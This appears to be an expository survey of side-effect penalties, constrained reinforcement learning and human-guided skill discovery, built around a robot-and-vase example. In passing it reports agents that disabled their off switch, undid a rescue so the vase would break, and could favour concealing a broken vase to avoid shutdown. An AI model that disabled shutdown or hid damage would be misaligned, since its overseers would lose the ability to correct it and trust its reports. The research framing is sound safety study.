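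Sometimes the pairs are enough. Suppose the robot knows that exactly one act in the room is forbidden. If the pairs are box and vase, door and vase, and lamp and vase, the forbidden act must be breaking the vase, because only that act appears in all three. Even if a finite number of pairs are wrong, the robot can find the forbidden act by counting how often each act is missing from a pair. A list of allowed acts is less robust to errors here. If it may contain a single error, it can include every act in the room and so fit every possible rule. Reactions can therefore be very informative if the robot already knows something about how rules and reactions work.

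People also react only to what they notice. Kazemipour and colleagues point out that human supervisors may never be available in the evening. A robot that treats silence as approval could learn that the vase is off limits only until the owner goes to bed. If it instead learned to predict her reactions and applied those predictions at night too, it would protect the vase, but it might also apply her daytime objections to things she wants done at night.

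### Norms learned before the robot enters the room

A robot controlled by a pretrained language model doesn't meet the first premise, because it has more than its own experience to learn from. The model's training text includes many warnings, apologies, insurance claims and stories about broken heirlooms. These are negative examples, although most weren't written to train robots.

This prior knowledge also makes Gold's theorem less of an obstacle. If the model's knowledge narrows the possible rules to a finite list, a learner that sees only acceptable behaviour can always learn the right rule in the limit. It guesses a rule that fits the examples so far and allows as little as possible, then permits more only when new examples require it. This strategy fails in the corridor only because the list of possible limits is infinite.

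The model's knowledge can't reveal which of the two rooms the robot is in, but it can tell the robot which is more likely. Suppose the model has learned that people want to keep 95 per cent of the vases in their homes, so the odds that breaking this one is wrong are 19 to 1. Bayes' rule updates these odds after an experience $e$:

$$\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid e)}{P(\text{fine}\mid e)}=\frac{P(e\mid\text{wrong})}{P(e\mid\text{fine})}\times\frac{P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{fine})}$$

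While the owner is away, every experience is equally likely in both rooms, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds stay at 19 to 1 however long the robot practises. Practising alone in the room can't improve the robot's judgement of whether the vase matters, though it may weaken the norms the model already had. If those norms survive and going round the vase takes only a few extra steps, the robot will leave it intact in both rooms. The owner will be glad of that in 19 houses out of 20, and in the other one can still throw the vase out on Saturday.

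## Definitions of harm that need no examples

A robot that knows nothing about vases could still follow a general rule against disturbing the room. Several researchers have tried to write such a rule by defining harm by the kind of change it involves, for example one that limits what can be done later or that nobody can undo. If such a definition worked, designers would no longer need to list specific things to avoid, such as vases, lamps and wall sockets.

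Most versions subtract a penalty from the task reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward as

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

where $s_{t+1}$ is the state that the action leads to, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state to compare it with, $d$ measures how far apart they are, and $\beta$ sets how much that matters. Unlike a constraint, a penalty leaves room for necessary damage. An agent that has to make an omelette must break some eggs, and the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty. The small gain from walking through a vase should not.

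### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues measure deviation by what the agent can still bring about. Let $R(x;y)$ be 1 if the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, and 0 if it can't. (Another version gives partial credit, which shrinks with the number of steps.) If $c$ is the current state, $b$ is the baseline state and there are $N$ possible states $y$, relative reachability is the average loss:

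$$d(c;b)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{y}\max\{0,\;R(b;y)-R(c;y)\}$$

Suppose the robot can stand in eight places and the vase can be whole or broken, which makes 16 states. While the vase is whole, the robot can reach all 16. Once the vase is broken, the robot can reach only eight, so the penalty is 8/16, or 0.5. In the earlier example, the return was 0.90 for the route through the vase and 0.82 for the route round it. With $\beta=1$, the penalty lowers the first return to 0.40, so the robot goes round. If there were no way round, the robot would still break the vase, because 0.40 is better than the 0 it would get by staying put. With $\beta$ above 1.8, it would stay put instead.

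A simpler measure depends only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. Any irreversible change then gets the maximum penalty of 1, so a robot that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability does increase with the damage, but each further vase adds half as much to the penalty as the one before. With two vases and 32 states, the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one vase and 0.75 for breaking both. A tenth vase would add only about 0.001.

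Krakovna and colleagues tested both measures in the gridworld where an agent has to move a box to reach its goal. With no penalty, or with the simpler measure, the agent took the short route and pushed the box into a corner. The simpler measure failed because even a harmless push leaves the agent on the other side of the box, unable to restore the exact starting position. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer, safe route. But calculating relative reachability exactly means comparing every pair of states, which is impractical outside small grids.

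### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, compare goals instead of states. The designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions, which need not have anything to do with the task. For each one, the agent learns $Q_i(s,a)$, the return it could get by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then pursuing that reward as well as possible. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises any difference from doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

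$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

The table gives made-up values for three auxiliary goals.

| Auxiliary goal | After doing nothing | After breaking the vase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase upright | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Robot in the far corner | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Shards on the floor | 6 | 7 | 1 |

The changes add up to 9 and the values after doing nothing add up to 24, so the scaled penalty is 9/24, or 0.375. With $\lambda$ at 0.67, the default in the experiments, breaking the vase lowers the reward by 0.25, more than the 0.08 the robot gains from the shorter route.

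AUP penalises gains as well as losses, so the last row counts against the robot even though the value in that row rises. Turner and colleagues chose this with shutdown in mind. An agent that people are about to switch off can attain very little, so disabling the switch increases its attainable returns, which AUP penalises. Agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, both in their tests and in those of Krakovna and colleagues. However, AUP also discourages improvements.

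The auxiliary rewards can be random. In the box gridworld, five random reward functions were enough to keep the box out of the corner. Turner and colleagues suggest that this works because the ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with the ability to achieve others. For instance, spilled paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor.

### How the baseline creates bad incentives

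The most obvious baseline is the starting state, but the world also changes without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in which a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry person. Once the person eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored. Agents with a relative reachability or AUP penalty measured against the starting state took the sushi off the belt. An agent with no penalty usually left it alone, so the safety penalty caused the interference.

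An inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the current state with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The person would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase that is about to fall off a belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline at every later step. Many agents took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back to break, a behaviour called offsetting.

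The stepwise inaction baseline from Turner and colleagues compares what happened with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalised once, when it saves the vase, so it gains nothing by undoing the rescue. Turner and colleagues compared versions of AUP in five gridworlds, and the table shows which versions completed each test without causing the side effect it checks for.

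| Version | Box in corner | Bumping into a person | Disabling off switch | Offsetting | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| AUP, stepwise inaction | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| AUP, starting state | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Failed |
| AUP, inaction | Passed | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| AUP, losses only | Passed | Passed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
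| Relative reachability, inaction | Passed | Passed | Failed | Failed | Passed |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalized gains. The full AUP agent used a perfect model of its world to predict delayed effects. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test.

The stepwise baseline also has faults. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) describes an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so the agent has no reason to close it. Closing the door would be a desirable form of offsetting. Lindner and colleagues want a baseline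 that lets an agent undo the side effects of its methods but not the outcome its task is meant to achieve, and conclude that no existing baseline does this.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues point out that if a car is on a winding road, inaction at any moment means a crash. Spilling coffee in the car makes little difference compared with a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for it.

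### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a larger and less predictable test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red ones. It earns nothing for green patterns, but they are fragile, and disturbing one can change cells well beyond it. A separate score, which the agent doesn't train on, compares the green cells with how they would have developed without the agent.

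Wainwright and Eckersley penalised agents for every cell that differed from its starting state. In levels with "spawners", which keep creating new cells at random, these agents tended to destroy the spawners, which stopped them from changing the board. When the penalty was large, agents did so little that they never completed their tasks.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) trained AUP agents on SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. That number became the auxiliary reward, so nobody decided what the reward should mean. The table compares the results with those of the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

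| Task | Side effects | Task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy levels | 28% as many | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% as many | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% as many | Lower |
| Build patterns near spawners | 39% as many | 111% |

On levels without spawners, agents trained with the simple starting-state penalty often caused fewer side effects than AUP agents, but they earned less reward. Near spawners, those agents usually earned no reward, so AUP's main advantage is in worlds that change by themselves. The researchers could not explain why four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than one. When they raised the penalty weight well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving.

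These agents also did a lot of damage before they began training with the penalty. After the random movement, they spent another million steps learning what they could attain under the auxiliary reward. This is acceptable in a simulator, but in a real room the robot would break the vase long before it had a reason not to.

### Learning to go back

*Leave no Trace* applies its safeguard during learning. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, train two policies that take turns. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy tries to return to the starting situation. Before the forward policy acts, the program checks how well the reset policy expects to do afterwards, and allows the action only if

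$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)>Q_{\min}$$

If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ estimates the probability that the robot can get back. Suppose the robot is about to step onto the stairs, the estimate is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.4. The reset policy then takes over and walks the robot back. As the robot learns to climb stairs, the estimate rises and the robot may go further.

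In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut outside resets by 78 per cent without slowing learning. A simulated arm that could push a puck out of its own reach learned its task with half as many outside resets as usual, though somewhat more slowly. A simulated cheetah near a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended with a higher reward. The method doesn't prevent every accident, since an untrained reset policy can fail to detect a danger. To reduce this risk, Eysenbach and colleagues train several estimates and can block an action if any of them is too low.

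This approach works better for the stairwell than for the vase. In the walking experiments, the reset reward was high when the robot stood upright, and a robot can still stand upright after breaking a vase. If the designer adds the vase to the definition of a successful reset, the robot has a reason to protect it, but the designer is then back to listing objects to protect. If the definition covers the whole room, the robot will also resist changes made by other people.

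An agent can also learn which changes are irreversible from the order of events it observes, as *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) explains in discussing earlier work. For example, vases break into shards, but the reverse never happens. In principle, a robot could learn this from unlabelled video, without breaking anything itself.

Reversibility and AUP are closely related. Turner and colleagues proved that if an agent can get from either of two states to the other in at most $k$ steps, the best returns from those states under any auxiliary reward differ by at most a fraction $1-\gamma^k$ of the maximum, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.996$, pushing a box that the robot can put back in five steps changes the best return under each auxiliary reward by at most 2 per cent of its maximum.

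### Preferences in the state of the room

The measures so far distinguish an intact vase from a broken one only by how hard each state is to restore. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah et al., 2019) points out that a room also contains evidence about what its occupants want, because they have already been acting in it. If a fragile vase stands intact in the middle of a busy room, people must have been walking round it.

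The algorithm assumes that a person spent $T$ steps pursuing an unknown reward and left the room in the state the robot finds it. It then works out which rewards make that state likely. As a made-up example, suppose someone who doesn't care about the vase has a 5 per cent chance of breaking it each time they cross the room, and someone who cares has a 0.1 per cent chance. After 100 crossings, the vase would survive with probability 0.006 in the first case and 0.905 in the second. Finding it intact therefore multiplies the odds that the person cares by about 150. An intact carpet isn't evidence of whether the person cares about it, since walking on it does no harm.

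The same reasoning can reveal things a robot should do. Robohub's *Learning preferences by looking at the world* explains that if there is a basket of apples near an apple tree, someone probably wanted to pick them.

The original algorithm had to consider every possible past, which is feasible only in gridworlds. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues trained networks to simulate people's actions backwards from the present. Their algorithm could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single snapshot of the robot performing it.

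An undisturbed vase, like a demonstrator's detour, is evidence left by people who knew what to avoid. But this approach can't distinguish an heirloom from a vase that its owner is about to throw out, since both owners have walked round their vases until now. It also depends on $T$. If the vase arrived yesterday and its owner has crossed the room once, its survival is almost no evidence that the owner cares about it. People also don't want everything they leave behind, so a robot that overestimates how carefully they arranged the room might conclude that they like dirty dishes.

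### Empowerment as a reward and as a penalty

Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can control what it later senses. Research on intrinsic motivation uses it as a reward, but Amodei and colleagues considered penalising it to keep agents out of positions where they could easily do harm. For example, they would prefer a cleaning robot not to bring a bucket of water into a room full of electronics, even if it doesn't plan to use the water there.

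"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also explains why penalizing empowerment wouldn't quite work. A button that cuts the power to a million homes adds at most one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not. If somebody writes down everything the agent does, its empowerment is at the maximum even though it may affect nothing else. And a robot could reduce its empowerment by breaking a vase, which removes the option of breaking it later.

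Suppose a designer gives an agent both terms, with weight $a$ on the reward and $b$ on the penalty. If both use the same empowerment $E$, the total is

$$aE-bE=(a-b)E$$

so the agent behaves as if it had only the larger term, at a reduced weight. In the earlier example, the robot had 4 bits of empowerment with the vase intact and 3 with it broken. With $a=1$ and $b=0.4$, breaking the vase costs 0.6. With the weights swapped, it earns 0.6. With equal weights, the terms cancel and the robot has no preference.

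A baseline would make the combination more useful. Let $E_0$ be the empowerment the robot would have if it did nothing, and let the total be $aE-b|E-E_0|$. With $a=1$ and $b=2$, breaking the vase lowers empowerment by 1 bit and changes the total by −1 − 2 = −3. If the vase blocks a gap, so that breaking it raises empowerment from 4 bits to 5, the change is 1 − 2 = −1. The robot leaves the vase alone in both cases. But it would also leave a door closed even if opening the door gave the robot more control. Empowerment was supposed to give the robot a motive to explore, and the penalty removes that motive.

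Even this version counts options without distinguishing between them. Krakovna and colleagues observe that if an agent destroys one possibility and gains another, its empowerment can stay the same. Relative reachability would register the loss because it compares states one by one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* suggests another compromise, minimising only the destructive part of empowerment.

### What people still have to choose

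None of these definitions mentions a vase, but each leaves several decisions to the designer.

| Method | What people choose |
|---|---|
| Relative reachability | How to describe states, the baseline, the penalty weight |
| AUP | The auxiliary rewards or how to generate them, what counts as doing nothing, the penalty weight |
| Leave no Trace | What counts as a successful reset, the threshold |
| Preferences from the room | Which features matter, how people behave, how long they have been there |

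Lindner and colleagues show how much such choices matter with the example of an AI agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for each kilogram of waste. The agent may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Changing the penalty weight doesn't help, because the penalty doesn't account for toxicity. The weight is also hard to set. A designer who starts with a high value and lowers it until the agent does something useful may find that it goes straight from doing nothing to doing damage.

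They add that a more capable agent could make the problem worse. If it can predict how each step it takes will alter next month's weather, every action has a huge effect, and the penalty discourages them all. The designer could describe the world more coarsely, but would have to decide which details don't matter.

Recent work has mostly moved these judgements rather than removed them. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but penalises only effects that make things worse. This requires estimates of how good each state is, which the paper takes from situations that the agent imagines. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), harm means doing worse than under a reference action, which the designer can specify or take from an existing policy. Surgery, for example, might count as harmful if the reference is a gentler treatment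 but not if it is no treatment.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a safe reward function must contain a prohibitive amount of information about what people really want. This is a reason to doubt that any short formula will be enough. A formula that counts reachable states contains hardly any of this information, though its baseline can supply some if people have already arranged the room to suit themselves.

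Even a penalty that targets the right harm can suppress useful behaviour. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that did one another favours, some of which broke the work of a team that wasn't present. Penalising the harmful favours reduced the harm, but partly because the agents helped one another less. An automatic check that traced each error to the code responsible worked better. The rate of harmful favours fell from 43.9 to 20.7 per cent, while the overall rate of favours rose from 77.5 to 87 per cent.

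### Harms that leave every option open

Suppose the robot reads its owner's diary aloud to a neighbour. Afterwards it can still stand in any of the eight places and leave the vase whole or broken, so its relative reachability penalty is 0. The penalty is also 0 if the robot insults its owner or lies to her. The designer could add the owner's memories to the description of the state, but then everything she notices becomes irreversible, including a "good morning" as much as an insult. To penalise the insult but not the greeting, someone has to say which memories are bad to cause.

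AUP can even favour concealment. Suppose the robot has already broken the vase and its owner will switch it off if it confesses. Silence is the baseline, so it carries no penalty, but confessing carries a large one because it greatly changes what the robot can attain.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) applied AUP's formula to language-model agents and dealt with such harms by giving up neutral auxiliary goals. In one experiment, a model played *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text game from the MACHIAVELLI collection, which has human labels for violations such as deception, betrayal and stealing. Five smaller models scored each possible action, one for harm and the others for honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. An action's penalty was the total difference between its scores and those of a baseline action, the one with the fewest violations. Separate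 model calls counted the violations using MACHIAVELLI's categories.

The method also sets the penalty weight automatically. After each action, it applies

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss from avoidable violations, $\alpha$ is the target rate and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.05$, a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.095 and a clean action lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 clean actions to cancel one violation.

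Without oversight, the violation rate was 21.5 per cent and the average game reward was 54.0. With a target of 15 per cent, the rate fell to 12.7 per cent and the reward stayed about the same, at 55.5. With a target of 5 per cent, the rate fell to 6.2 per cent, but the reward fell to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 of an agent that always chose the baseline action. The formula could register deception here because people had labelled examples of it and told a model to look for dishonesty. The formula controls only the long-run rate of violations, which Overman and Bayati warn makes it less suitable for very rare catastrophes.

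## How much human judgement is needed to steer self-taught skills

Overman and Bayati's method could detect deception only because people had labelled examples of it. If some human judgement is unavoidable, the practical question is how little is enough and what form it should take. Skill discovery is useful for studying this because methods such as METRA show what a robot learns with no guidance, including how often it rolls on its back.

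### A limit on cost

Constrained reinforcement learning separates what a learner should seek from what it must not exceed. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) traces the formulation to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. Besides the reward function, the designer supplies a cost function, which gives each action in each state a second number, and a limit $d$. In the notation of *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the task is to find

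$$\max_{\pi}\;J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return and $J_C$ is the expected total cost, discounted in the same way. Many algorithms turn this into a penalty with a weight $\lambda$ that adjusts itself:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;J_R(\pi)-\lambda\left(J_C(\pi)-d\right)$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. In the earlier example, pushing through the vase took two steps of contact and walking round it lost 5 points of speed reward, so a fixed penalty of 1 per step of contact was too small to protect the vase. If each step of contact instead has a cost of 1 and the limit is zero, $\lambda$ keeps rising until it passes 2.5, and the robot then walks round the vase.

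However, the limit applies to an average. With $d=0.1$, a robot that pushes through the vase in one run out of twenty has an expected cost of 0.1, which is allowed. The robot also has to discover which actions are costly, and many violations may occur before $\lambda$ is high enough.

*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes costs as "provided by the environment", but somebody has to build that environment and decide which behaviour has a cost. People can also supply the cost less directly. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) gives the examples of learning the cost from human feedback and inferring an unknown constraint when the reward is known.

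### One formula on a real robot

Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, applied a cost limit to a real four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. Their method, URSA, defines a skill as the average of some features over time. If the features record which feet are on the ground, for example, the averages 0.8, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3 describe a limp. In the main experiment, a network learned its own features by compressing the robot's joint angles and torso height into two numbers. The policy had to come close to whatever skill the program requested, earn as much reward as possible for moving forward, and keep its expected total cost at or below zero. The cost at each step was

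$$c=0.7-u$$

where $u$ is a hand-written score for how upright the robot is. URSA also draws its new skills from a list that only features from safe states, those with $u$ above 0.7, can enter.

This formula is more lenient than it looks, because standing very straight has a negative cost that can offset a fall. If $u$ is 1 when the robot stands and 0 when it lies on its side, the robot could lie down 30 per cent of the time and still have a total cost of zero, ignoring discounting. In a second experiment, where the robot had to follow speed commands, Grillotti and colleagues counted only shortfalls below 0.7, so standing straight could no longer offset a fall.

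URSA trained on five hours of real-world data. In simulation, its skills covered four times as many combinations of average joint angles as those of two comparison methods. One of these methods learned a single gait and the other learned eight. When the researchers disabled joints or whole legs, URSA performed best in five of nine simulated cases and three of five real ones. The researchers didn't remove the safety limit in any of these comparisons, so the results don't show how many falls it prevented.

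The human input was small: a cost formula with one threshold, a reward formula, a choice of sensor readings, and someone to return the robot whenever it left the training area. But the cost depends only on the robot's posture, so a robot standing perfectly upright would have a cost of −0.3 even if it had just broken a vase.

### Eight videos

People can often recognise a bad movement without being able to write a formula for it. DoDont, a method from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, uses short videos instead. A network $\hat p$ learns to tell from two consecutive frames whether they come from a video of good behaviour or bad. DoDont then multiplies METRA's reward by the network's output:

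$$r=\hat p(s,s')\,(\phi(s')-\phi(s))^{\top}z$$

A step that would earn 0.8 under METRA earns 0.76 if $\hat p$ is 0.95, and 0.04 if $\hat p$ is 0.05.

DoDont therefore gives bad behaviour little reward but doesn't forbid it. The weighting could even create a loophole. Under METRA, a robot that earns a reward of 3 by running forward loses it if it goes back. Under DoDont, it could roll back, lose almost nothing, and then run forward for another 3. In a small room, where the robot can't keep running forward, repeating this could increase its total reward.

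Kim and colleagues mostly used four good and four bad videos. With running as the good example and random movements as the bad one, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run upright in all directions, although each video showed only one direction. METRA on its own mainly learned to roll. In another test, the good videos showed robots moving right and the bad ones showed them moving left, into an area the researchers had declared hazardous. Robots trained with DoDont largely stayed on the safe side, while those trained with METRA explored both sides.

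A hand-written reward did even better at avoiding the hazardous side, which is easy to define. It was worse at teaching a simulated cheetah to run without flipping, because running sometimes triggered the penalty for flipping. This suggests that formulas work well for specifying where an agent should go, and videos work well for showing how it should move.

One good video and one bad one were enough for the four-legged robot to learn to run. The bad examples sped up learning. When Kim and colleagues raised every weight below 0.5 to 0.5, so that bad behaviour still earned half the usual reward, the robot took much longer.

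The count of eight does not include the work of producing the videos. The good videos came from policies that had trained for more than 2 million steps on the true task reward, so someone had already written a reward for running and solved the task. For a robot arm in a simulated kitchen, the good videos were an entire existing dataset. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the videos must show the same setting as the training, and that such videos are not readily available in practice.

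Training on so few examples can also teach a network the wrong distinction. If the four videos of broken vases were all filmed in the evening, a network might learn that darkness is bad. When Yang, Moerland and colleagues tested DoDont on the cheetah using only camera images, the cheetah flipped in more than 35 per cent of episodes. DoDont's network had classified the videos with over 97 per cent accuracy, but partly by using the colour of the ground. Kim and colleagues had foreseen this problem and avoided it by giving their policy joint positions instead of images in such tests.

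### Preferences, and a weight with a sign

Videos chosen in advance can't cover behaviour that nobody expected. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, therefore collect judgements during training. Their method, HaSD, learns a score $r_{\text{human}}$ from a person's choices between pairs of clips, as in Christiano and colleagues' backflip experiment. The total reward is

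$$r=\alpha\,r_{\text{human}}+r_{\text{skill}}$$

where $r_{\text{skill}}$ is the reward from LSD, the unguided method.

The main test took place in a circular room with four hazardous areas. Instead of a real person's judgement, it used a formula that favoured paths which went far from the start and avoided the hazards. A controller with no information about the hazards then combined the learned skills to reach various goals.

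| Skills learned with | Goals reached | Average hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| LSD, no guidance | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Preferences first, variety second | 68.9% | 3.9 |

HaSD nearly halved the cost while reaching almost as many goals, but it still took some dangerous routes. With only 40 comparisons, it was no better than LSD at avoiding hazards. In a test with real judgements, the researchers themselves made 1,400 comparisons in an hour by looking at pictures of paths from earlier runs. The results were similar to those with the formula, though noisier. People who didn't know the method, or who had to watch a robot's whole body, might well need longer.

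HaSD also collects human comparisons only after a period of unguided training, because people learn little from comparing two clips of aimless movement. This period lasted 30,000 steps in the circular room and 150,000 with more complex robots, and a real robot could break many vases in that time.

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the human score counts. Suppose entering a hazard earns 1 for variety and has a human score of −3.

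| $\alpha$ | Reward for entering the hazard |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 |
| −0.5 | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 |

Hussonnois and colleagues warn that a negative $\alpha$ can produce skills contrary to human values, and recommend keeping it positive. With the sign reversed, the same 1,400 comparisons that trained the robot to avoid hazards would train it to seek them, and more accurate comparisons would make it better at finding them.

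The people who make the comparisons contribute to the reward, but whoever runs the training controls $\alpha$. An extended version of HaSD gives users some of this control by training the policy to behave differently for values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so that each user can pick one afterwards. A user who chose 0 would get skills that ignore the hazards. A user who entered −1 might not get the opposite of what people wanted, because the trained policy worked poorly outside the range used in training. A reversed sign is therefore mainly a danger during training, when few of the people who gave feedback would be able to notice it.

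### Naming the behaviour

When people compare two clips, they indicate which is better but not what either clip shows. This becomes a problem when a robot should learn many kinds of skill. In a later paper, *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana ask people to name the behaviour in a single clip, such as "running", or mark it as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels. The method, SRSD, assigns each skill one of the named behaviours and rewards it with the logarithm of the network's probability for that behaviour. A skill assigned to running receives a reward of about −0.1 if the network gives running a probability of 90 per cent, and −2.3 if the probability is only 10 per cent.

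The paper proves that labels work better than comparisons as the number of types grows. Let $q$ be the share of irrelevant clips and $K$ the number of relevant types, all equally common. A label is informative with probability $1-q$. A comparison about one chosen type is informative only if exactly the right kinds of clip come up, one of that type and one of another:

$$P_{\text{comparison}}=\frac{1-q}{K}\left(1-\frac{1-q}{K}\right)$$

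If half the clips are irrelevant, a label is informative half the time however many types there are, while a comparison is informative 11 per cent of the time with four types and 3 per cent with sixteen. In a navigation test with up to sixteen target areas, HaSD's coverage began to get worse at four areas, while SRSD still covered all sixteen fairly evenly.

On four simulated robots, SRSD with 1,400 labels generally outperformed the unguided methods. When the skills were used without further training, SRSD outperformed ComSD, an unguided method, even with 40 labels. But the comparison favours SRSD, because the relevant types were the tasks in the final test and a program generated the labels from those tasks' reward functions, so the labels gave SRSD information about the test in advance.

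The researchers also tried human labels in the navigation test, giving 400 in about 20 minutes. The resulting skills looked much like those from simulated labels, even though the two sets of labels disagreed in 30 per cent of cases, partly because people accepted paths that ended just outside a target area and the program rejected them. In separate simulations, getting 10 per cent of the labels wrong did little damage, but getting more than half wrong severely weakened the skills before any further training.

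SRSD's labels describe what a behaviour is, not whether it is acceptable. Pushing a box across the room and pushing it through a vase could both be labelled "pushing a box". Kim and colleagues treated flips as behaviour to avoid, whereas SRSD's cheetah learned to backflip because backflips were on the list of relevant skills, and nothing about the movement itself determines which treatment is right.

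In *COLLIE*, Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of labels needed by using the robot's plentiful unlabelled experience to arrange its skills so that those with similar meanings lie close together. A few human judgements can then guide a whole region of skills, with no need for a separate network trained to predict what people want. They report that the method avoids hazardous behaviour with minimal feedback.

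### Two sentences and a foundation model

Yang, Moerland and colleagues' method, FoG, needs no videos or labels for the new task. Like DoDont, it multiplies METRA's reward by a score, but the score comes from a foundation model. For robots with joint readings, a person describes the task and asks ChatGPT or Claude to write the scoring function. For the half-cheetah, this function checks whether the angle of the robot's front exceeds 90 degrees.

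For camera images, FoG uses CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text. The person writes two descriptions, such as "The simulated two-leg robot stands normally" and "The simulated two-leg robot flips over". The score is 1 if the image matches the first description better and a lower number, usually 0, if it matches the second better.

In the image-based cheetah test, FoG flipped the least among the methods that learned to move widely, and it covered about as much ground as METRA. It could also teach postures that are hard to define. Ten people watched videos of a simulated humanoid and chose FoG's skills over METRA's as more "twisted" 90 per cent of the time.

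A score of 0 for bad states can be too strict. With that setting, a four-legged robot flipped less than 20 per cent of the time but hardly left its starting point. With a score of 0.1, the flips disappeared and the robot explored much more. FoG also had trouble with two restrictions at once. When the cheetah was supposed to avoid both flipping and the right-hand area, it stopped flipping but still went right.

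A single word in the instructions can reverse the result here too. The published prompt for the half-cheetah specifies a function that returns 1 if the robot has flipped over. Someone has to swap its outputs before using it as a score, or the robot would earn full reward only while upside down.

FoG removes the need to film or label each new behaviour, which could save a great deal of work. Yang, Moerland and colleagues write that it eliminates the need for human involvement, but the judgement still comes from people. CLIP learned what "flips over" looks like from pictures paired with human text, and ChatGPT and Claude learned from human writing, so FoG reuses old human data for a purpose that the people who produced it never considered. Written principles work for language models in the same way, because a short text can have a large effect when the model has already learned a lot about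 what the words mean.

Reused judgement can fit the new situation badly. When CLIP sorted frames from demonstration videos into good and bad, it was right only about 70 per cent of the time. It also had no information about which ground was hazardous, so the researchers described the ground's colours in their sentences. For the vase, someone could write "an intact vase" and "a broken vase", and nobody would have to break one for a video. But a person who didn't think of the vase wouldn't write those sentences, and CLIP can't distinguish an heirloom from a vase that is about to be thrown out.

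The score also depends on one state at a time, and Yang, Moerland and colleagues note that it may therefore miss whether a robot acted in the right way. An image of an intact vase on the floor doesn't show whether the robot set it down gently or dropped it.

### Blocking the act before it happens

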